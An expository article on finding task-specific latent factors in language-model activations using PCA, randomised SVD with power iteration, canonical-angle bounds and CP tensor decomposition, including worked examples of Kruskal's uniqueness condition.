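# Finding task-specific factors in neural network activations with randomised linear algebra and tensor decomposition

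## Activations, low-rank structure and latent factors

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer takes as its input. In a large language model, that list contains several thousand numbers per layer for every word or so of text. Researchers who want to know what happens between input and output can record the activations on many inputs, arrange them as a table or a tensor (an array with three or more axes), and look for a few patterns whose sum nearly reproduces the data. They can find these patterns using low-rank approximation for tables and tensor decomposition for tensors. Such arrays soon grow too large for exact methods to be practical, so many implementations use randomised linear algebra, which computes with a small random compression of the data, called a sketch, and introduces a small error.

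The patterns matter mainly if they correspond to something the network does. A model that can translate into French and copy a string of letters might show one pattern when it translates and another when it copies, and someone who had found both could watch for them or switch one off. But a decomposition returns components for any array, including one filled with random numbers. A component that looks like "translation" may be part of how the network translates, or it may be an artefact of the method, the preprocessing or the choice of prompts. Much of the work in this area goes into finding out which.

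### From a prompt to an array of numbers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. LLaMA-3-8B, a Meta model that Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, use as their running example, has 4,096 hidden units and 32 layers, so each token starts out as 4,096 numbers. Every layer then adds to that vector twice. The attention block adds information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token position separately, adds a vector that it computes from the result. If x(ℓ) stands for the vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) for the output of attention and m(ℓ) for the output of the MLP, then

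x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

and, written out from the start,

x(ℓ) = x(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ).

Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives this as the reason for the name "residual stream", and the view goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that the output of an early block stays available to every later block because the contributions add up.

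The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block takes it as input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, justifies the omission on the grounds that, for a fixed input, the step is close to a linear map with a single scaling number. But that number changes from one input to the next, so raw activations from different prompts are not on the scales at which the next block would receive them. A prompt with a very long vector can therefore dominate a decomposition of raw activations simply because of its length.

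Strictly, an activation is the whole vector at one layer for one token of one input. For 1,000 prompts, the layer-16 activations of the last token, from which the model predicts the next token, can be stacked as rows to form a 1,000 by 4,096 activation matrix, which holds about 4.1 million numbers. Keeping all 32 layers gives a 1,000 by 32 by 4,096 activation tensor of 131 million numbers, whose three axes, or modes, are prompt, layer and hidden unit. If each prompt has 200 tokens, keeping every token brings the total to 26 billion numbers, or about 52 gigabytes at two bytes per number, even for this modest experiment on a small model.

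### Rank, singular values and principal components

Suppose every row of the activation matrix were the same pattern over the 4,096 hidden units, multiplied by a strength that depends on the prompt. Then 1,000 strengths and the pattern's 4,096 values, 5,096 numbers in total, would determine all 4.1 million entries. Such a matrix has rank one, and the rank of any matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. Real activation matrices almost always have the highest rank their size permits, because each row differs at least slightly from every linear combination of the others. It is therefore more useful to measure how closely a sum of a few rank-one matrices approximates the activation matrix.

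The singular value decomposition (SVD) answers that. It writes any matrix X as

X = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u has one entry per prompt, and each v has one entry per hidden unit. The u's are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. The singular values σ are non-negative and run from largest to smallest. Keeping only the first k terms of the sum gives the closest matrix of rank k, measured by the sum of squared errors. Storing ten terms of the example above takes about 51,000 numbers, an eightieth of the original. The first ten v's also span a subspace, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Much of what follows depends on the difference between knowing a subspace and knowing the individual directions in it.

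Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean of each column from a matrix and then takes the SVD. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most from prompt to prompt, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Without this centring, the first component often points mostly towards the average activation, which all prompts share and so carries no information about any task.

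The explained variance of a component is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. If the singular values are 10, 5, 2 and 1, their squares add up to 130, and the components explain 77%, 19%, 3% and about 1% of the variance. The matrix has rank four, but the first two components explain 96% of the variance. Effective rank measures this concentration, and it has several definitions. One common formula divides the square of the summed variances by the sum of their squares, which here gives 1.6. Another counts the components needed to reach 95% of the variance, which gives 2. A third scales the singular values so that they add up to one and takes the exponential of their entropy, which gives 3.0. Because these definitions give different values for the same matrix, effective ranks are hard to compare unless their formulas are stated.

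By these counts, trained networks appear to use far fewer dimensions than they have. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that layers eight to eleven of a trained transformer each occupied at most about 175 dimensions, and that all four together occupied 183. If the layers had used separate subspaces, the total would have been several hundred. This overlap is encouraging for attempts to describe many layers with one set of directions, but it is also roughly what the running sum would produce, since each layer's vector contains the previous layer's. A pattern that persists across depth may show only that some early block added it and nothing later cancelled it.

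Explained variance also measures only the size of a component. A component could account for most of the variance because it tracks prompt length, yet have almost no effect on the answer. Keeping only the ten largest components could then discard a smaller one that determines whether the answer is in French or German.

### From a component to a task

A latent factor is an unobserved component that is added to others to approximate the activations. It assigns a weight, called a loading, to each entry of each mode. In an SVD term, u holds the loadings on prompts and v holds the loadings on hidden units. In the three-way array, a factor would also have loadings on layers.

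Suppose 500 of the prompts ask for a translation and 500 ask for a copy, and one factor loads heavily on the first group and hardly at all on the second. The factor may not represent translation, because the translation prompts also contain more French, and perhaps longer sentences, and a factor that tracked either could show the same loadings. A factor is task-specific if it is active on one task, matters to performance on that task, and matters much less to performance on others. Loadings bear only on the first condition. Testing the other two requires changing the activations and measuring what happens to the output.

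Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, note that a factorisation of a matrix into two smaller ones, X = ABᵀ, is never unique, because the columns of B can be any basis of the same subspace. If the directions in B are rotated or skewed, a change to A can keep the product the same. The SVD selects one factorisation by requiring orthogonal directions, but training does not require a network's directions to be orthogonal. If the network's directions for translation and copying were 60 degrees apart, PCA could find the plane that contains them but could not return both. By contrast, the CP decomposition, which writes a tensor as a sum of outer products with one vector per mode, is unique under mild conditions.

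All of this assumes that directions are the right thing to look for. The case for studying combinations of hidden units rather than single units is fairly strong, because individual units often respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues also observe that nothing in the residual stream singles out the axes of individual units, although the nonlinear function inside an MLP block does, since it acts on each unit separately. The stronger assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per concept. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which some concepts take this form, from a strong version, in which all do. Linear classifiers that extract concepts from activations support the weak version, as do experiments in which adding a direction changes the model's behaviour. Against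 the strong version, they list features that interact nonlinearly and features that spread over several interacting subspaces. A latent factor model can find linear structure but will miss or break up the rest.

### Where the idea comes from and where it stands

PCA dates from work by Pearson in 1901 and Hotelling in 1933. Psychologists used factor methods to explain tables of people's test scores in terms of a few underlying abilities. When they began collecting scores under several conditions, the tables gained a third axis. Tarasov and colleagues trace the main tensor decompositions to this psychometric work, which Tucker published in 1966 and Carroll and Chang and, separately, Harshman published in 1970. Physicists studying quantum systems of many particles developed related tools independently.

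Neuroscientists work with arrays of the same shape, with neurons, time and repeated trials as the modes, and they also use the CP decomposition, which they call tensor component analysis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that one neuron responds to many kinds of thing in both brains and artificial networks, which gives both fields a reason to look beyond single neurons. Studying the neurons of an artificial network together predates the current interest in it. In 1991, Elman applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network, an earlier architecture that takes in a sentence one word at a time, and traced the path of the state from word to word.

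In a January 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues list PCA, SVD and non-negative matrix factorisation (a variant that allows no negative loadings) as common ways of decomposing activations, but say they are no longer the predominant methods for language models. Their main reason is that these methods can return at most as many directions as there are hidden units, so 4,096 units give at most 4,096 directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that only a few are active at a time.

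The leading alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network trained on the activations of the model under study. Its first layer, the encoder, turns an activation into a much longer list of values, called latents, nearly all of which are zero. Its second layer, the decoder, stores one direction per latent and adds up the directions of the active latents to reconstruct the activation. Training favours a close reconstruction and few active latents. There can be far more latents than hidden units, which removes the limit on the number of directions. However, the reconstructions lose information that the model uses. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder of 16 million latents, the model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The worry about artefacts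 also applies to autoencoders as well as factor methods, because the latents depend on the training text. Autoencoders trained on chat data had good latents for a model's refusal of harmful requests, which those trained on general text lacked.

The counting argument almost rules out using a matrix decomposition to get a full inventory of a model's features. There are still enough directions to look for ten tasks in 4,096 dimensions, although if features do overlap as the hypothesis holds, each principal component is likely to be a mixture of several. The argument applies only to matrices because, as Borsoi and colleagues point out, a CP decomposition can have more components than a mode of the tensor has entries.

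Tensor methods, however, have barely been tried for this purpose. Tarasov and colleagues, writing in August 2026, divide the uses of tensor methods in language models into seven stages, from tokenisation to interpretability. Tokenisation has no published work, and interpretability is the next least developed stage. For interpretability, they discuss a paper on notation and three other studies. Bilinear MLPs replace the usual MLP with a version that a three-way tensor of weights describes exactly. PolySAE adds products of latents to the decoder of a sparse autoencoder. TensorLens rewrites an entire transformer as one four-way operator that depends on the input. None of the three arranges activations into a tensor by prompt, layer and hidden unit and then factors it. The few studies that do this with language models are recent, so much of the evidence on how such factors behave has to come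 from neuroscience and smaller networks.

Tarasov and colleagues still consider interpretability the most promising of their seven stages, but they warn that the factors of an activation tensor do not automatically correspond to topics or grammatical roles. The factors can be read as probabilities only if they are non-negative and properly normalised, and in most decompositions of language models they are neither.

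## How randomised methods find a low-rank subspace

A randomised SVD compresses a large matrix into a much narrower one and does most of its computation on the narrower matrix. The method took its modern form in *Finding structure with randomness* (Halko, Martinsson and Tropp, 2009). Suppose X holds the activations of one million tokens at one layer, with one row per token and 4,096 columns, and a researcher wants its 50 largest components. The target rank is k = 50, and p is a small number of spare columns, here 10. The algorithm has five steps.

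1. Draw a random matrix Ω with 4,096 rows and k + p = 60 columns, whose entries are independent normal numbers with mean zero and variance one.
2. Multiply the activations by it. The product Y = XΩ is the sketch, which describes each token by 60 random weighted sums of its activation instead of 4,096 numbers.
3. Orthonormalise the columns of Y, which means replacing them with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace. These vectors form the matrix Q.
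4. Project the activations onto that subspace by computing B = QᵀX, a matrix with only 60 rows and 4,096 columns. The product QB approximates X.
5. Take an ordinary SVD of the small matrix, B = ŨΣVᵀ, set U = QŨ, and keep the 50 largest terms.

The columns of V are patterns over the hidden units, and the columns of U hold their loadings on tokens, as in an exact SVD.

To see why random mixtures preserve the large components, write ω for one column of Ω and put the SVD of X into the product:

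Xω = σ₁g₁u₁ + σ₂g₂u₂ + σ₃g₃u₃ + …

Each g is the inner product of ω with one of the v's. Because the v's are perpendicular unit vectors, the g's are independent normal numbers with variance one, so how strongly each u tends to appear in the sketch depends only on its singular value. If X had rank exactly 50, then 50 such columns would span its column space with probability one, and the method would make no error. A real activation matrix also has thousands of small components, which tilt every column of the sketch slightly out of the subspace of the large ones. With exactly 50 columns, one of the large directions can be almost absent by chance. Adding the p spare columns, called oversampling, makes this much less likely, and Halko and colleagues find that 5 or 10 often give excellent results.

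### How large the error can be

Halko and colleagues proved a bound on the average error over random draws of Ω. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, and X_k stands for the best rank-k approximation:

E‖X − QQᵀX‖ ≤ √(1 + k/(p − 1)) · ‖X − X_k‖

For k = 50 and p = 10 spare columns, the factor is 2.56. It would be 7.1 with p = 2 and 1.4 with p = 50.

The error is usually closer to the optimum than this. The bound holds for every target rank up to 58 with the same 60-column sketch, so the error is limited by whichever rank gives the lowest bound. If the variance of the i-th component falls off as 1/i, the sketch's average error is at most 1.10 times the best rank-10 error. The best rank-10 error is only 1.16 times the best rank-50 error, because so much of the variance lies in the tail. The sketch's average error is therefore at most 1.28 times the best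 rank-50 error, half the original factor.

Epperly and Webber (2026), in *Sharp analysis of sketched least squares and randomized low-rank approximation*, found the tightest error bound provable from only the rank of the matrix and the size of the sketch. For the example above, it improves on the older bound by less than 1%. In their experiments, it nearly matched the actual error on matrices with ten equal large singular values and the rest equal and 100,000 times smaller, but it overestimated the mean squared error by a factor of about 2.5 on matrices whose singular values fell as 1/i². The size of the overestimate depends on the whole spectrum, and there is no good theory of it yet.

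Epperly and Webber also tried other kinds of random matrix, including sparse ones and ones filled with +1 and −1, which can take less computation to apply. With 20 or more columns, all of them performed about as well as matrices with normally distributed entries. With fewer columns, some of the sparse and ±1 matrices occasionally cancelled out a dominant direction when the large components lay along single coordinates. Very small sketches are therefore probably a poor choice for activations in which a handful of hidden units carry most of the variance.

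### Power iteration

When the singular values fall slowly, thousands of small components together can swamp the large ones in the sketch. Power iteration, also called subspace iteration, counters this by multiplying the sketch alternately by Xᵀ and X. After q rounds,

Y = (XXᵀ)^q XΩ.

After q rounds, the repeated multiplication has raised every singular value to the power 2q + 1 without changing the singular vectors. A component 90% as strong as another is 73% as strong after one round and 59% as strong after two. Halko and colleagues recommend one or two rounds for most purposes.

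Their bound in the spectral norm, which measures the largest error in any single direction, shows how much power iteration can help. For 4,096 hidden units, a target rank of 50 and a sketch of 100 columns, the expected error without power iteration is at most 53 times that of the best rank-50 approximation. One round of power iteration lowers that factor to 3.75, and two rounds lower it to 2.2.

Rounding can undo the benefit. Two rounds raise the singular values to the fifth power, which spreads them over such a wide range that rounding erases the small ones. By Halko and colleagues' rule of thumb, two rounds in single precision lose every component whose singular value is below about 4% of the largest. An activation matrix with a dominant average direction could easily lose its task-related components this way. Any careful implementation prevents this by orthonormalising the columns after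 each multiplication, which adds little computation.

### When randomisation is worth using

A dense SVD of the million-token matrix takes about 10⁶ × 4,096² = 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, counting each multiply-add as one operation and ignoring constant factors. Multiplying the same matrix by 60 random columns takes 2.5 × 10¹¹, about 68 times fewer. The projection in step 4 takes the same number, and the remaining steps take far fewer. Each round of power iteration adds two more multiplications of this size, so two rounds bring the total to about 1.5 × 10¹², about eleven times fewer than the dense SVD.

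The number of passes over the data can matter more than the arithmetic. The algorithm needs 2(q + 1) passes, or six with two rounds of power iteration. If nobody has stored the activations, each pass means running the language model on all the text again. Single-pass variants avoid this by keeping two sketches, one that mixes the columns and one that mixes the rows, and updating both as each token arrives. With a second random matrix Ψ, the approximation is

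X ≈ XΩ(ΨᵀXΩ)⁺ΨᵀX,

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that solves a least-squares problem. The least-squares step makes a further error. If the row sketch is twice as large as the column sketch, at 120 and 60, the expected squared error roughly doubles.

Reaching high accuracy in a single pass takes many more multiplications of the matrix by a vector. Epperly and Webber compared how many each method needs to guarantee a squared error within 10% of that of the best rank-50 approximation. The two-pass version needs 1,100, and the single-pass version needs more than 20,000 in the worst case. That is more than the activation matrix's 4,096 columns, so single-pass sketching would be pointless at that accuracy.

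For a single layer, a simpler one-pass method is to accumulate the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix XᵀX and the column means as the tokens arrive, then decompose the resulting covariance matrix exactly. The matrix has 16.8 million entries and takes 67 megabytes at four bytes each, however many tokens there are. Its eigenvectors are the principal components, and a second pass can compute the loadings on tokens if needed. Accumulating XᵀX takes about 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, as many as the dense SVD, but they are plain matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very fast. Passing one million tokens through a model with eight billion parameters takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations, several hundred times more, so a sketch would reduce the total computation very little. The main drawback of the covariance method is that it squares the singular values, which makes the very small ones inaccurate.

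For one layer of a current model, randomisation is mostly a convenience, and for 1,000 prompts it has no real advantage because an exact SVD is trivial to compute. It becomes useful when the table is wide as well as long. Placing all 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B side by side gives 131,072 columns. The covariance matrix would then occupy 69 gigabytes and take about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations to accumulate from a million tokens, compared with 8 × 10¹² for a 60-column sketch. Sketches also help when there are many matrices to decompose or when the calculation is repeated throughout training. *Randomized Algorithms for Low-Rank Matrix and Tensor Decompositions* (Pearce and Martinsson, 2025) describes extensions to tensors.

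### A small residual and the right subspace

All the bounds so far concern the residual, the part of X that the approximation leaves out. A small residual means that the approximation reproduces the activations well, but the algorithm may still have found different directions from those of an exact SVD.

When a matrix has just two singular values, 1.00 and 0.99, a one-component approximation can have close to the smallest possible error and still use the wrong direction. Choosing the first singular direction leaves a spectral-norm residual of 0.99. Choosing the second, which is 90 degrees away, leaves 1.00, an increase of only 1%. A one-column sketch would do little better than chance at finding the first direction. The median angle between its left singular vector and the true one would be about 45 degrees, and two rounds of power iteration would reduce that only to about 44. The wrong direction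 would matter little for compressing the matrix, but someone looking for the strongest pattern of hidden units would get the wrong answer about as often as the right one.

Canonical angles measure how much two subspaces of more than one dimension differ. The first canonical angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors, one from each subspace, that are perpendicular to the first pair, and so on, giving k angles for two k-dimensional subspaces. Two different planes through the origin in three-dimensional space share a line, so their first angle is zero and their second is the tilt between them. If the columns of M and N are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of MᵀN are the cosines of the canonical angles.

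The largest angle deserves the most attention. Two 50-dimensional subspaces could share 49 directions and be at right angles in the fiftieth, yet their average angle would be only 1.8 degrees. If the fiftieth direction separated French from German output, the subspaces would differ in the only direction that mattered to the study.

How accurately a sketch finds a subspace depends on how sharply the singular values drop after the k-th. Saibaba (2018), in *Randomized subspace iteration*, bounded the canonical angles between the exact subspace of hidden-unit patterns and the one that the sketch produces. The tangent of the largest angle is at most

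(σₖ₊₁/σₖ)^(2q+2) · c,

where c depends on the random draw and is roughly √((n − k)k), or about 450 for 50 components of 4,096 hidden units. Suppose a researcher wants the bound to guarantee an angle below six degrees. If σ₅₁ is half of σ₅₀, six rounds of power iteration are enough. If it is 99% of σ₅₀, the bound calls for more than 400. Actual angles are usually smaller than these worst-case figures, but no reasonable amount of computing makes up for a missing drop. There is one piece of good news for work on activations. The exponent for the patterns over tokens is 2q + 1, so the patterns over hidden units, which are the ones most researchers want, come out more accurately.

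The same dependence appears in older theorems that have nothing to do with random sampling. Davis and Kahan proved one for eigenvectors, and Wedin extended it to singular vectors. In simplified form, if the approximation differs from X by an error matrix E, then

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / gap,

where θ is the largest canonical angle and the gap is the k-th singular value of X minus the (k + 1)-th singular value of the approximation. An error of 0.01 with a gap of 0.5 allows an angle of about one degree. The same error with a gap of 0.01 allows any angle at all.

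The relevant gap is between the last singular value inside the subspace and the first one outside it. If the first three singular values are 1.00, 0.99 and 0.30, the plane of the first two components is easy to find, but the individual directions within it are not. When two singular values are nearly tied like this, it is sensible to report the plane. If they are exactly equal, the SVD doesn't determine the individual directions, and even an exact algorithm returns an arbitrary pair.

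Researchers have studied residuals far more than angles, and *Efficient Bounds and Estimates for Canonical Angles in Randomized Subspace Approximations* (Dong, Martinsson and Nakatsukasa, 2022) describes the understanding of angles as relatively limited. The paper derives bounds that use only the singular values and help a user divide a fixed number of multiplications between oversampling and power iteration. According to the results it reviews, a sketch of 1.1*k* columns, where *k* is the number of components, is usually enough for a good residual. Its own bounds on angles become useful in practice from about 1.6*k* columns, which for 50 components means 80 columns instead of 55. Anyone who wants to interpret the directions should probably start with 1.6*k* columns, and should check the singular values around the cut-off before trusting the subspace.

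### What agreement between random seeds shows

Because Ω is random, two runs on the same activations can give different answers. Pearce and Martinsson suspect that worries about reproducibility helped to keep randomised methods in a small niche until the 2000s. These worries are mostly unfounded for residuals, since Halko and colleagues showed that the probability of a residual far above the typical one shrinks extremely fast with oversampling. At p = 10, the probability that the residual exceeds their simplest bound is below one in a billion. Individual directions can still change from run to run when singular values are close together.

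Repeating the calculation with several random seeds measures this variation, but a user can often estimate it from a single run. *Efficient error and variance estimation for randomized matrix computations* (2022) does this with the jackknife, a statistical technique that here leaves out one column of the random matrix at a time and measures how much the result changes. A shortcut formula avoids repeating the computation for each omitted column, and the method applies to the subspace as well as to the approximation of X. It is best to compare whole subspaces between runs before comparing single vectors, because a vector can change sign without changing its meaning, and two vectors with nearly equal singular values can rotate within a plane that doesn't change.

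*Make the most of what you have* (2025), in a chapter on the jackknife, describes variance as a measure of random fluctuations in an algorithm's output. Ten seeds that return the same subspace show that the calculation is stable for this matrix, but the subspace could still be wrong because all ten runs could share an error. For example, the rounding problem described above would make every run lose the same small components. Agreement across seeds also doesn't show that the result is stable under resampled data, where a different set of prompts might give a different subspace. Even an exact SVD, which doesn't vary across seeds, can return components that are artefacts of the prompts.

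### Two tests on neural networks

*Low-Rank Compression of Pretrained Models via Randomized Subspace Iteration* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2026) tests randomised SVD, with and without power iteration, on the weights of two image classifiers, VGG19 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. On the largest weight matrix in VGG19, which measures 4,096 by 25,088, the plain randomised SVD had a spectral-norm error about twice the optimum, averaged over 20 random draws. One round of power iteration reduced the error to 1.3 times the optimum, and three rounds reduced it to 1.1 times. An exact SVD of this matrix took 2.33 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, and at rank 200 the randomised version with three rounds was 51 times faster. On a matrix from the transformer, the plain version's error exceeded four times the optimum at rank 500, while two or three rounds kept it below 1.2 times at every rank tested.

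These differences greatly affected accuracy when Pourkamali-Anaraki compressed all the linear layers together and tested the networks, without retraining, on images from ten classes.

| Network and rank kept | No power iteration | One round | Three rounds | Uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, 20% of full rank | 59.3% | 77.5% | 78.6% | 82.6% |
| ViT-B/32, 40% of full rank | 16.8% | 74.1% | 77.2% | 90.6% |
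| ViT-B/32, 20% of full rank | 0.1% | 2.0% | 6.4% | 90.6% |

The experiments used no oversampling, which puts the plain method at somewhat of a disadvantage. Still, the jump from 16.8% to 74.1% is a strong argument for using at least one round of power iteration on matrices like these. Three rounds gave nearly optimal approximations in the single-layer tests, so better sketching could hardly have restored the transformer's performance at 20% of full rank (last row). The network evidently depends on components with small singular values.

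The second study, *LASER* (Çakar, Raghu and Zheng, 2026), compressed activations. It trained a tiny recursive model, a network of about 3.4 million parameters that applies the same transformer block 24 times, to find paths through 11 × 11 mazes. Training normally stores the activations from every step to compute gradients later. LASER instead stores their coordinates in a small subspace, which it updates with one round of power iteration per batch. If the subspace retains less than 95% of the length of a batch's activations (about 90% of their sum of squares), LASER adds directions, and if the problem persists, it computes an exact SVD.

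This cut activation memory from 2.85 to 1.14 gigabytes. The compressed models solved 69.7% of the validation mazes on average and the uncompressed ones 62.3%, a difference that Çakar and colleagues do not consider statistically significant. But each average comes from five training runs with a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points. If the runs are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 23 points, so the test could easily have missed a loss of 20 points. The seeds varied the training run, so the spread measures differences between trained networks and depends little on the accuracy of the subspace.

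Compression varied a great deal within the model. At one site inside the MLP, 128 directions out of 3,072 were enough throughout training. At the two sites with 512 dimensions, the subspace grew to 500 and 510 directions, which gave almost no compression. Those final ranks may be somewhat too high, since LASER adds directions readily and drops them only when it resets, but they are still a reason not to assume that every activation matrix in a network has low rank. Çakar and colleagues add that the mazes are probably a favourable case. The model's input has only five kinds of token, and the model solves every maze with the same strategy, so language would likely need more directions and its subspace would likely be less stable.

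Both studies tested compression, and neither tried to interpret a component. They measured success by accuracy and memory, which depend only on the subspace, so their results can't show whether any one direction in it corresponds to something the network does.

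## When a tensor decomposition determines individual factors

Suppose a toy network has two hidden units, and a researcher records both at one layer on two prompts. With hidden units as rows and prompts as columns, the activations are

X = (2 1; 1 1),

where the semicolon separates the two rows. This matrix is the sum of two rank-one patterns:

(2 1; 1 1) = (1 0; 0 0) + (1 1; 1 1).

But X is also the sum of (2 1; 0 0) and (0 0; 1 1), in which each pattern uses a single hidden unit. The SVD gives a third sum, with the perpendicular hidden-unit vectors (0.85, 0.53) and (−0.53, 0.85). All three sums reproduce X exactly, so we can't use the activations alone to choose between them.

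This is the rotation problem. Write X = BAᵀ, where the columns of B are hidden-unit vectors and the columns of A are prompt vectors. For any invertible matrix M,

X = (BM)(M⁻¹Aᵀ),

so the directions in BM fit exactly as well as those in B. Despite the name, M can stretch and skew the directions as well as rotate them. With ten factors, M has 100 free numbers. Rescaling the factors accounts for ten of these, and the other 90 change their directions. According to *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020), a matrix decomposition can be unique only if the matrix has rank one or the components meet a strong condition such as the orthogonality that PCA imposes.

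### How a third mode removes the freedom

For prompt i, hidden unit j and layer k, a CP decomposition with R factors has the form

T(i, j, k) ≈ a₁(i)b₁(j)c₁(k) + … + a_R(i)b_R(j)c_R(k).

Each factor has one pattern b over the hidden units, and only its strength varies, as the product of a prompt loading a(i) and a layer loading c(k). The smallest R that makes the sum exact is the rank of the tensor. Borsoi and colleagues point out that a CP decomposition is a joint factorisation of several matrices. In the layout above, the slice of the tensor at layer k is

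Xₖ = BDₖAᵀ,

where Dₖ is a diagonal matrix of the factors' loadings on that layer. A and B are the same at every layer. A mixing matrix M that fits one layer therefore has to fit all the others too, and usually it doesn't.

For example, suppose the toy network now has a second layer and two factors, one for copying and one for translation. The first prompt asks for a translation that leaves a code unchanged, so it involves both factors, and the second prompt asks only for a translation.

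| Factor | Hidden units | Prompts | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Translation | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |

Copying is equally strong at both layers, while translation is three times as strong at layer 2. Adding the two factors gives the slices

X₁ = (2 1; 1 1) and X₂ = (4 3; 3 3).

PCA without centring, applied to these eight numbers with the two slices side by side, recovers neither factor. The first direction over hidden units is about (0.78, 0.63) and accounts for 99% of the sum of squares. It lies 6 degrees from the translation vector and 39 degrees from the copying vector. It is closer to translation because the translation factor has 20 times the sum of squares of the copying factor. The second direction has to be perpendicular to the first, which puts it 84 degrees from translation and 51 degrees from copying.

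Comparing the layers recovers them exactly. Both factors have a loading of 1 on layer 1, so X₁ = BAᵀ. At layer 2 the loadings are 1 and 3, so X₂ = BDAᵀ, where D has 1 and 3 on its diagonal. Multiplying the second slice by the inverse of the first cancels the prompt vectors:

X₂X₁⁻¹ = BDAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹B⁻¹ = BDB⁻¹ = (1 2; 0 3).

The columns of B are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the vectors it only rescales: (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3. These are the true hidden-unit vectors, and each eigenvalue is the ratio of a factor's loading on layer 2 to its loading on layer 1. Solving X₁ = BAᵀ then gives the prompt vectors, (1, 0) and (1, 1). The calculation does not assume that the directions are perpendicular.

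This method is called simultaneous diagonalisation. Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, remarks that people have rediscovered the idea behind it many times. A real activation tensor has far more prompts and hidden units than factors, so an implementation first projects both modes onto R-dimensional subspaces to make the slices square. It also replaces X₁ with a weighted sum of layers, so that no factor has a loading of zero in that slice. Rhodes's proof shows that every layer then leads to a matrix with the same eigenvectors. With more than two layers, comparing the eigenvectors is a quick check on the model, since large differences between layers suggest that the activations don't have the CP form.

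### Factors with the same layer profile

The calculation depends on the two factors changing by different proportions between layers. Suppose copying also had the layer vector (1, 3). The second slice would be X₂ = (6 3; 3 3), which is exactly three times the first, and

X₂X₁⁻¹ = (3 0; 0 3).

Every vector is an eigenvector of this matrix. Layer 2 only repeats the information in layer 1, so all the decompositions of X₁ from the start of this section are possible again.

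In a larger tensor, proportional layer vectors make only the factors that have them ambiguous. Rhodes proved that if the prompt vectors are linearly independent and so are the hidden-unit vectors, factors with proportional layer vectors are determined only as a group, through the subspace they span. If two of ten factors have proportional layer vectors and no other pair does, the activations determine the other eight individually, but only the plane spanned by these two.

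Exact proportionality is unlikely in real data, but near-proportionality causes a similar problem, because small measurement errors can greatly change the recovered factors. If copying has the layer vector (1, 3) and translation has (1, 3.1), then X₂ = (6.1 3.1; 3.1 3.1). An error that lowers both entries in the top row by 0.1 (about 2% and 3%) changes the recovered translation vector from (1, 1) to (0, 1), a rotation of 45 degrees. In the original example, the same error rotates it by only 1.5 degrees.

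This is a concern for the residual stream, where each layer's vector contains the previous layer's. If early blocks add two patterns and later blocks change neither, both patterns have nearly constant loadings across the later layers, and the layer mode does little to separate them.

### Kruskal's condition

In 1977, Kruskal found a general condition for uniqueness. It uses the k-rank of a set of vectors, which is the largest number k such that every choice of k vectors from the set is linearly independent. This can be much lower than the ordinary rank. The vectors (1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have rank three, but their k-rank is one, because the first two are proportional. If the k-ranks of the prompt, hidden-unit and layer vectors of an R-factor decomposition satisfy

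k(prompts) + k(hidden units) + k(layers) ≥ 2R + 2,

then the tensor has rank R and no other decomposition into R factors exists.

Uniqueness, as defined in *Coupled tensor models for probability mass function estimation* (2025), allows two harmless kinds of change. The factors can come in any order, and the vectors within a factor can be rescaled as long as the changes cancel. For example, doubling a prompt vector and halving the matching hidden-unit vector leaves the factor unchanged, as does reversing the sign of both. A negative loading on a prompt therefore means little until one knows the signs of the other two vectors.

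In the toy example, R is 2 and each mode has two vectors that are not proportional. The k-ranks add up to 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, which meets the minimum of 2R + 2 that Kruskal's condition requires. If the layer vectors are proportional, the sum is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and the condition fails. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so this failure alone does not prove that the factors are undetermined. However, *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) shows that uniqueness requires a k-rank of at least two in every mode, and proportional layer vectors have a k-rank of one.

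The condition is easy to meet when there are few factors. If the vectors are linearly independent in every mode, the k-ranks add up to 3R, which is enough for any R of two or more. *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* (2025) states this as a corollary for tensors with three or more modes. The condition also holds if the prompt vectors are linearly independent, the hidden-unit vectors are too, and no two layer vectors are proportional, since the sum is then at least R + R + 2. For the tensor of 1,000 prompts, 32 layers and 4,096 hidden units described earlier, vectors in general position satisfy Kruskal's condition for up to 1,030 factors.

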